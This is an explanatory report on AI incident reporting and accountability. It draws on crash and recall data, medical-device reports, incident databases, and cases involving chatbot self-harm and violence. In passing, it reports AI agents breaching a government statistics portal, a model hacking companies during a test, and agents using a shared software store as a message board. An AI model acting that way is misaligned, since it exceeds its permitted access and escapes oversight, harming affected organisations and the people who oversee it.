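| How close to harm | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mainly events that caused harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Anonymous or confidential | Known to the regulator, and perhaps to the public |
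| What follows | Sharing lessons with other providers and centres | Audits, orders, penalties and public disclosure |

California's system mixes the two. Companies must file reports under their own names, but the reports go to an emergency-services office and are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general brings enforcement cases, and the office may pass reports to other state agencies, so a developer cannot rely on it for confidentiality the way a pilot can rely on NASA.

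### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief proposes changing the existing systems rather than replacing them. Only part of what it proposes is in force in the EU or California, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

| Recommendation | Closest existing measure, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | None is mandatory; the EU's voluntary code asks for near-miss data after a serious incident |
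| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Partial: California requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use; the EU's coverage is disputed |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | None; the federal key practices recommend partnering with outside auditors and evaluators |
| Make it easier to attribute agents' actions | No requirement |
| Specify the data that frontier developers must preserve | Partial: the AI Office can order retention in particular cases, and the EU code asks companies to keep incident documentation for five years |
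| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | None in the EU or California |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Partial: the AI Office can make a company's commitments binding, but developers have no routine duty to share lessons |

Several of these measures depend on one another. An independent investigator can do little if the company has deleted the logs, and a rule on preserving logs will not help a victim who cannot tell whose agent was on its server. Better attribution would also make companies more likely to be caught, which would give them more reason to report early.

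The hardest combination is mandatory reporting of near misses with a safe harbour. GovAI wants companies to be required to report and to do so candidly, but Wei and Heim found that systems with two goals are rare. A pilot could test this combination by protecting near-miss reports for a year or two, then comparing them with what independent researchers and whistleblowers found over the same period. The safe harbour would have failed if researchers and whistleblowers kept finding serious incidents that the companies knew about but had not reported.

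Sharing lessons could start sooner, because it needs no new penalties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, argues that managing these risks requires getting timely, actionable information to the right people. For the Hugging Face breach, those people would include every developer whose test environment has the same kind of shared software store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. These developers need to know about the weakness before their own agents find it, and they can fix it without knowing who was to blame.

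## What existing reports and databases show

The United States runs two large reporting systems that cover AI products. Companies that operate driverless cars have had to report crashes since 2021, and manufacturers of medical devices, many of which now contain AI, have had to report failures for decades. There are also public databases of incidents that people and software collect from the news. These records have helped expose particular faults, but they are much weaker evidence on whether AI systems are getting safer or whether reporting has made them safer.

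### The US crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive without a person supervising them, and advanced driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Otherwise, a company could leave out a crash because the software had handed control to the driver a second before impact.

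Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, and set a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting automated-vehicle crashes that only damage property.

A crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, shows how the order works now. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency about the crash the same day, said the child had minor injuries, and on 28 January, five days later, filed the report that the order required. NHTSA opened an investigation.

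Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most of the reports involved property damage rather than injury. The totals include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault, and NHTSA warns that one crash can produce several reports if more than one company files or if new information arrives.

### Crashes per mile

Reports nearly doubled in a year, but driverless cars also drove much further. As with complaints about the emergency-call tool, a count of reports also depends on use and on people's willingness to report:

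reports = use × failures per use × share of failures that somebody reports.

If reports rise by half while use triples, the rate per use halves. That is an improvement only if people are as willing to report failures as before.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and use separately, then sort the resulting trends into four categories. A trend is "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use falls, "escalating" if both are growing, "concentrating" if use is shrinking while harm per use grows, and "receding" if neither is growing.

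Automated vehicles drove an estimated 57 million miles in the US in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By that estimate, reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of crashes rose.

The mileage for 2025 is a rough estimate. Waymo publishes its own mileage from time to time, but its share of all driverless miles had to be guessed. The figure used is the average of Waymo's 49% share of the industry's miles and its 68% share of crash reports. If the true share was 49%, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 reports per million miles, and if it was 68%, about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate falls in either case.

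The 2025 amendment is harder to adjust for. It took effect halfway through the second year, and its $1,000 damage threshold may have excluded minor scrapes that companies would have reported in 2024, so some of the fall in the rate could come from the new rules rather than better driving. NHTSA could check this by applying the new threshold to older reports that describe the damage well enough.

An improving crash rate also doesn't show that reporting caused the improvement. Companies had other strong reasons to prevent crashes, and they may have expanded onto easier roads. Tracking individual faults gives better evidence of what reporting does.

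### Waymo's recalls

US manufacturers must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that one exists, and remedy it. For a driverless car, the remedy is often a software update, which still legally counts as a recall. The requirement applies even if there has been no crash, so defect reports include some of the near misses that the crash order leaves out.

Waymo has filed several safety recall reports in the past year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Every affected car had new software by the time Waymo filed the report in December 2025.

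NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles that began after one empty car encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026. Waymo changed how its fleet operated the same day, which is about the best result that monitoring can achieve. It reported the defect on 1 May and was still working on a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

The recall over freeway construction zones is less encouraging. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) starts with six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. A company safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. The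 committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, seven weeks after the committee's first meeting. It began updating the software of 3,871 vehicles on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, prioritise these zones over other hazards and slow down when they might be in one.

It did not solve the problem. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Days later, the company issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over places where a person directs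 traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that 11 entries into closed lanes led to the new recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that the remedy was still in development and that, according to Waymo, nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

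Regulators and Waymo acted on these entries before anyone was hurt, which is a success for a system that counts near misses. But Waymo's operational changes in April did not prevent the events in May, and the software update in June did not prevent those in the autumn. Monitoring the cars after a recall matters as much as the report, because a completed recall is evidence that a company has installed a remedy, but not that the remedy works.

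It is also unclear how much of this the reporting duty caused. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 20 April and again on 19 May, before it had decided that it had a defect to report. The duty did add a public, dated record from which any regulator could learn that the same fleet had made a very similar mistake before.

Waymo is also in an unusually favourable position because it owns every affected car, which makes it both provider and deployer. It can see what each car did, stop the whole fleet from using freeways and install an update without asking anyone. The maker of the emergency-call tool, by contrast, would have to learn of a fault from one dispatch centre and persuade the others to act on it.

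### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, is the best-known case of a company that reported a crash but left out the worst part, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

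Cruise staff met officials the next day and played them a video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant the video to show officials what happened. They did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the playback in some meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the crash order also left out the dragging. The California DMV said it had seen footage only up to the car's first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency.

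The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaves after a collision. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case, in which it admitted submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the driverless-taxi business that December.

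The three payments total about $2.1 million, very little compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. A regulator that can stop a company from operating is therefore much more likely to get a full account than one that can only fine it, as long as the regulator can find out when an account is incomplete.

In this case, several agencies dealt with the same company, compared what they knew and had a video to check. The emergency-call tool would leave no video. Its provider could truthfully report that the tool had ranked a call low and that an ambulance had arrived late, without mentioning that the same version had done this before. A reporting form should therefore include direct questions about the facts a company would most like to omit, such as what the car did after the impact in a crash, or how many similar errors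 the provider has found after a faulty ranking.

### AI medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain medical device failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again.

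*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 FDA-cleared AI devices with 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023, an average of little more than one report per device over 14 years. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app for 275, together 63% of the total.

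The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. By either figure, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

All 943 reports omit where the event happened. The date is missing from 32%, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with about 13%. Location matters a lot for AI because a model trained on patients at one hospital may do worse at another, and nobody can look for that pattern in reports that don't identify the hospital.

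The categories are also unreliable. MAUDE sorts reports into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and 91% of the AI reports were classed as malfunctions. Only two were classed as deaths. Both concerned users of the glucose monitor, and neither report indicated that the device was to blame. Babic and colleagues argue more broadly that the idea of a malfunction fits a broken part better than it fits drift, or a model that works well overall but badly for one group of patients.

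The number of reports about a product may depend more on its maker than on the product. Babic and colleagues suggest that the companies with the most reports may simply be the most diligent. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* gives the example of a company that makes a radiotherapy planning program, which reported more than 90 small problems itself and resolved them all without a recall. A hospital that chose the products with the fewest reports would avoid this company and might buy from one that never reports anything.

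Hardian, a consultancy that advises companies on medical-device regulation, also identified 244 stand-alone AI devices in ten categories with no reports and no recalls. Its search seems to have missed some reports, because Babic and colleagues found two for one of those categories, software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. But two is still very few for a category with 83 devices. Hardian's explanation, that people see errors and don't report them, is more plausible than that there are no errors.

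Another explanation is that some errors don't have to be reported. Suppose the FDA cleared a program that finds 95% of strokes, and a hospital runs it on 2,000 stroke patients a year. It will miss about 100 of them while performing as its maker promised, so it is arguably not malfunctioning. A miss that contributed to a death or serious injury would still be reportable, but somebody would have to notice the connection, and a radiologist who caught the stroke anyway would have no harm to report. The miss rate therefore can't be calculated from individual reports, and measuring it requires a study that compares the software's answers with the patients' diagnoses.

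Recalls offer a partial check on adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined every AI device that the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023 and found that 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for devices without AI. More devices were recalled than had reported adverse events, so manufacturers or the FDA must have learned of some faults in other ways, such as internal testing.

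The FDA has since taken some steps towards better monitoring. In August 2025 it updated its guidance on plans that let a manufacturer get specified software changes approved in advance, which could bring repairs to hospitals sooner. The next month it asked the public how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect drift. Neither step changed what an adverse-event report must contain.

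### Incidents collected from the news

Most AI products are neither cars nor medical devices. The main public records of incidents involving them are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to Mengesha and colleagues, volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each one describes an incident. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them. When the researchers counted, the database held 1,460 incidents, and the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

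The AI Incident Database depends heavily on a few people. A group of 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions (84%). Most of them submit articles they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what they read.

An incident must meet six conditions to reach either database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record. The record must reach somebody willing to publicise it, the people who run the database must find the story, and the story must fit the database's definition. If each condition excluded half of the remaining incidents, only about 1.6% would reach the database (0.5⁶).

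Some harms are more likely to be reported than others. A driverless car that hits a child near a school will probably be in the news the same day, but a hiring tool that shortlists too few women may never be, because no single applicant knows what happened. Mengesha and colleagues add that the databases favour English-language stories and victims with the means to make themselves heard. A lack of reports from rural Indonesia, for example, is therefore not evidence that AI works well there.

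Duplicate entries inflate the counts. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of one another, so coverage of an accident in March, the resulting lawsuit in June and the verdict the next year can become three separate incidents. Some entries also describe a general trend, such as the risk that chatbots pose to teenagers, rather than a particular event.

The researchers searched for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matching entries from the United States for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. In the AI Incident Database, 12 entries for the same year represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all of them from two entries that described widespread problems. The number of entries in either set is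 therefore close to meaningless as a measure of harm.

### Estimating harm without reports

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the true number of such conversations by combining figures from OpenAI with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also disclosed how often different models responded to difficult conversations in the way it wanted.

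The estimates are about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while their number rose by two-thirds. The developers' safeguards seem to have improved, but more people in danger received a bad answer.

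This estimate is far more informative than the few incidents in the databases, but it rests largely on one company's account of its own product. OpenAI decided which responses counted as good, and the researchers assumed that its rates held for every other chatbot. Allowing for rough margins of error, they give a 59% probability that the trend is mitigating, a 10% probability that it is escalating, and a 31% probability that it can't be classified. An authority would learn much more if it could require every large provider to publish the same figures, using the same definition of a bad response.

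For other harms, even a rough estimate is impossible. Nobody keeps a full count of how often US state and local police use facial recognition to search for suspects, so a rise in known wrongful arrests could reflect more searches, less accurate searches or more lawsuits. Efforts to estimate successful AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies failed for a similar reason, since attackers don't disclose unsuccessful attacks.

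### The study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to check whether companies were following rules on monitoring and reporting. They began with 1,365 records, removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases they considered irrelevant, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then searched the database's articles and labels for signs that a company had met particular provisions of the EU AI Act, EU data-protection law and a voluntary US framework.

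For 77.1% of the 480 incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. Companies detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Users, journalists, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the other 456. The study coded 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as compliant or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

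The comparison is partly circular, which makes it weaker evidence for monitoring than it appears. The study judged compliance with Article 72 partly by how the incident was detected, along with keywords about monitoring. An incident that a company detected itself was therefore more likely to be rated compliant than one detected by someone else. Chance could hardly explain the reported gap (*p* < 0.001), but this is unsurprising when one measure forms part of the other.

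Keywords also don't reliably show what a company did. A journalist who writes about a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention the software maker's weekly accuracy checks, and the maker may not have told anyone about them. The study found no evidence of a data-protection impact assessment in 99.6% of incidents, but these assessments are usually internal documents, so their absence from news stories is weak evidence that they weren't done. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from non-compliance and say they are not making legal judgements, but they describe the 77.1% as non-compliant.

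That label is wrong because companies could not breach Article 72 before it applied to them. It did not apply to anyone before August 2026, and probably has no practical effect until December 2027. Many of the incidents also took place outside the EU or involved systems that the Act would not class as high-risk.

The finding that companies detected only 5% of incidents depends partly on which incidents become public. Suppose companies detected 500 of 1,000 faults and fixed most of them quietly, so that only 5% of the 500, or 25, reached the news. If outsiders discovered the other 500 and 91% of those became public, that would add 455. The database would then hold 480 incidents, and companies would have detected about 5% of them, even though they had detected half of all the faults. The researchers acknowledge this bias, and also that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other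 ways.

The study is more useful as a description of how the public learns about AI failures. If outsiders reveal about 95% of the incidents that become known, complaint channels and access for researchers are a large part of the current system. The study also found signs of a recall, suspension or withdrawal in 57.5% of incidents, mostly after harm had occurred. Keywords are a little more reliable for this finding, because a journalist covering a failure would usually mention that the company had withdrawn the product.

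### Does reporting reduce harm?

Even a perfect version of that study would not answer this question, because complying with a monitoring rule doesn't necessarily mean hurting fewer people. The best evidence comes from cases where someone can trace a decision that stopped a particular harm back to a particular set of reports.

The RotaShield vaccine is one of the clearest examples of a case where incident reports helped identify a harm that trials had not established. It protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea, and went on sale in the United States in 1998. In the trials before its approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to distinguish from chance. By July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of the same problem. Health officials suspended their recommendation that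 month, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

Later estimates put the added risk at roughly one in 10,000. At that rate, vaccinating all of the roughly four million infants born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 obstructions a year. Many doctors never report side effects, but the reports still prevented most of these obstructions, because they were rare enough without the vaccine for 15 cases to stand out. Common harms are much harder to detect this way. For example, ambulances arrive late for many reasons, so 15 late arrivals would not point to a fault in the software that ranked the calls.

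The withdrawal also ended plans to use RotaShield in poorer countries, where rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year and the vaccine would probably have saved far more lives than it endangered. Officials learned of the risk from reports, but they still had to weigh it against the vaccine's benefit, and the right decision differed from one country to another.

The evidence on whole reporting systems is thinner. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that such systems can prevent costly accidents and recalls. They also note that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents could cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, and judge that the benefits would probably be far greater. But estimates of what cyber incidents cost vary widely, so that judgment is a forecast rather than a measured result. Aviation has become much safer over the decades it has collected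 confidential reports, but engines, navigation and training also improved in that time, and nobody can say with much precision how much of the safety gain came from the reports.

For AI, there are examples of individual repairs, such as Waymo's response to the flooded road, but no good estimate of how many injuries reporting has prevented. An experiment to measure this would be difficult to run. Suppose ten dispatch centres got a button for reporting bad rankings and ten did not. If the reports led the provider to repair the tool, all twenty centres should get the repair, because withholding it from half of them would be indefensible. The comparison would then show little difference between the two groups, even if the button had saved lives.

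A more practical test is to track each fault after its repair and measure how often it recurs per unit of use. If the provider can find every recurrence in its own logs, this rate does not depend on people's willingness to report. For Waymo, the test would compare how often its cars entered closed lanes per million freeway miles before and after the June update. NHTSA could require such a figure a few months after every software recall and publish it beside the original report.

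## Does real-time mitigation strengthen accountability?

A provider can stop a fault within minutes and never have to explain it to anyone. Suppose the company behind the emergency-call tool notices one night that an update is pushing stroke patients down the list, and restores the earlier version at every dispatch centre before morning. Callers are safer, but nobody outside the company has asked why it released the update or how many patients waited too long.

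### What accountability means

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI system, the actor is the provider or the deployer, and the forum might be a regulator, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and a parliament acts on it. But consequences have to be possible, because otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only providing information.

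Responsibility concerns whose job or choice something was. The dispatcher is responsible for sending the ambulance whether or not anyone asks her about it. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm or accept a penalty, and a company can meet it by settling a lawsuit without explaining anything. Transparency means outsiders can see information. If the provider publishes its error rates but nobody is in a position to question them, Bovens would not call that accountability, though he regards openness as an important precondition for it.

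Calling an organisation accountable can also simply be praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality of people and organisations that behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold them to account. A company with excellent filters may have the virtue, but it is harder to say whether its filters contribute to the mechanism.

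Monitoring can show what the system did. Mitigation adds decisions that the provider needs to explain, such as whether to block an answer, suspend an account or leave it alone. Reporting takes the facts and the explanation to a forum. Questioning the provider, judging its conduct and imposing consequences depend on the forum and the law behind it.

### The argument

The case for thinking that real-time mitigation makes providers more accountable has four premises:

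1. Live detection tells the provider that its system is causing harm or is about to.
2. A provider that knows of a harm and can stop it has a duty to act.
3. Each intervention, and each failure to intervene, leaves a dated record.
4. An outside body can obtain that record and impose consequences.

If all four premises are true, a forum can establish what the provider knew, when it knew it and what it did. The duty in premise 2 gives the forum a standard to judge the provider by. A provider with no live safeguards could more easily say that it did not know.

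### Harms that no monitor sees

Premise 1 fails for harms that a monitor cannot recognise, such as a hiring tool's bias against women or a chatbot user's slow withdrawal from friends. Outsiders also found 456 of the 480 incidents in the study by Mumtaz and colleagues, though publicity skews that figure.

To strengthen accountability, detection only has to give the provider information it would otherwise lack, but this information covers some harms better than others. A company that screens for weapons recipes but not for discrimination becomes easier to question about weapons, while its accountability for discrimination does not change.

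It is also unclear whether a company knows something when only its software has detected it. OpenAI has put the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning at 0.15%. If that rate already applied in spring 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, 750,000 people showed such signs each week. Spending ten minutes on each person would have taken more than 3,000 full-time reviewers.

No company could fairly be blamed for leaving some of those alerts unread, but a forum can fairly ask how it chose which ones a person would read. If 20 alerts about one user in a week triggered a review, for example, the forum can ask why the threshold wasn't ten. The company set that threshold deliberately and in advance, so it is a better subject for questions than any single alert.

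### Does knowledge create a duty?

There is a strong moral case for a duty to act when an AI provider's own product is doing harm. The provider supplied the product, may be earning money from it and can usually stop it with little effort or expense. This sets it apart from a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning, who in most American states has no legal duty to help.

The case is weaker when a user would cause the harm away from the product. A chatbot company can close the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack, but it cannot prevent the attack itself, only warn someone who might be able to stop it. A mistaken warning could send armed police to an innocent person's home.

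The law makes a similar distinction. From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to correct or suspend a dangerous system. American courts are much more reluctant to require anyone to protect people from a third party. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the Supreme Court of California held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

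A duty that depends on what a company knows also gives it a reason not to monitor. Suppose a tool without live monitoring seriously injures ten people a year, and victims win 10% of their claims because they cannot show what the company knew. The company pays one award a year. Monitoring would prevent six of the injuries, but the other four victims could cite the company's own alerts and might win 30% of the time. The company would then pay 1.2 awards a year, more than it paid without monitoring, even though it injured fewer people.

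In general, if monitoring prevents a share *m* of injuries and raises a victim's chance of winning from *a* to *b*, the company's payments go up whenever

(1 − *m*)*b* > *a*.

In the example, the break-even value of *b* is 25%. Lawmakers could shield the company's records to keep *b* low, but that would take evidence away from victims. They could instead raise *a* by making it easier to win against a company that kept no records. If *a* rose to 20%, a company without monitoring would pay two awards a year and save money by starting to monitor. The calculation leaves out reputation, the cost of monitoring and the possibility that the people running the company want to avoid injuring anyone.

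### What the record leaves out

The record in premise 3 is usually private. A filter that blocks 10,000 answers a day may produce 10,000 log entries that nobody outside the company sees. Successful mitigation can also keep an event out of the reporting system, because most reporting duties apply only once harm has occurred. A failure to intervene may leave no trace either, since a filter can't log a problem it didn't detect.

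Better record-keeping would help with the last problem. A provider could store the monitor's score for each output, including scores too low to trigger action, along with the threshold and the date of any change to it. When a person decides not to act, they could write down the reason, since an investigator would often learn more from one such note than from the records of many automatic blocks.

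### Who can ask for the record

Records do little for accountability if the people who want answers have no power to get them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

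The newspaper acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, since it asked a question and could damage Google's reputation. But a newspaper cannot compel an answer, and it has to know enough to ask. Courts have more power and occasionally act quickly. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a Californian woman who alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within about a week of her lawsuit, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing. OpenAI had already suspended it, but the order stopped the company from reversing that decision on its own.

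### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI disputes their case, which relies heavily on the company's safety technology.

The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

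Even on the family's account, detection was unreliable. The complaint alleges that the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. It also cites later tests in which the model he used always responded safely to a single request for self-harm instructions, but did so only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. A monitor that scores each message separately has a similar weakness, because it can miss danger that is clear only from earlier messages.

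It is uncertain how much anyone at OpenAI knew. The lawyers cited counts of this kind when they first sued, before OpenAI would normally have had to hand over internal records. They may have obtained some scores by running the messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers. If so, those scores are good evidence of what OpenAI's software could detect, but weaker evidence that a person received a warning.

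What OpenAI knew became more important in October 2025, when the family changed its theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. According to TIME (2025), the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them. They could try to prove this without showing that anyone was following Adam's conversations. On the day of the first lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If it had learned this before April 2025, the family could argue that it knew the product was unsafe for users like Adam.

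OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and argues that Adam had described suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) also reports the company's claim that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This is the same kind of evidence as the flags, but here the defence is using it. It may support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were working, but it also raises the question of why the system never did anything stronger after recognising a danger so many times.

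The record reached a court partly by chance. According to the complaint, the parents learned of ChatGPT's role only because they searched their son's devices after he died. Nobody at OpenAI had a clear legal duty to tell them.

The family's lawsuit asked for parental controls, age verification and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI introduced some of these without a court judgment. In September 2025 it added parental controls, which can alert a parent when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. The lawsuit may have hastened this, but OpenAI would probably have faced pressure to do something similar anyway.

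### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to a letter OpenAI later sent to Canada's minister for AI, human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account in June 2025 and did not contact the police.

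Software flagged a danger, people reviewed it, and the company banned the account and kept a record. Few real cases are likely to fit premises 1 and 3 better. But the ban protected OpenAI's service much more than it protected the town. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Closing the first account may even have removed the company's best means of monitoring someone it had already identified as a possible threat.

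OpenAI says her activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, which Seek Your Sounds quotes as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's own investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police. Newer complaints allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the team's leader was involved and said that political and public-relations factors played no part. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

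A note of the reviewers' reasoning, written at the time, could settle much of this. It would be better evidence than the ban itself of whether the company exercised care, but only a court or other body that can compel its disclosure is likely to see it.

Canadian authorities did not have that information when they needed it. British Columbia's government says OpenAI attended a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention any concerns about the attacker. OpenAI says it contacted the police on its own initiative after learning of the shooting.

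OpenAI has since changed its rules. It promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). It will also report credible threats when a user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. Global News reports that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

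Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called the steps "immediate actions to strengthen safety and accountability". They may well improve safety, but their effect on accountability depends on whether somebody outside OpenAI can check that it makes the referrals. Solomon also said that the company would reassess old cases under the new criteria, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. OpenAI has promised some transparency about its reports to police.

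Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require them to have protocols for conversations involving suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for a change to the Criminal Code. Meanwhile, the province has joined victims and their families in suing OpenAI in California, seeking an explanation it could not demand under its own law.

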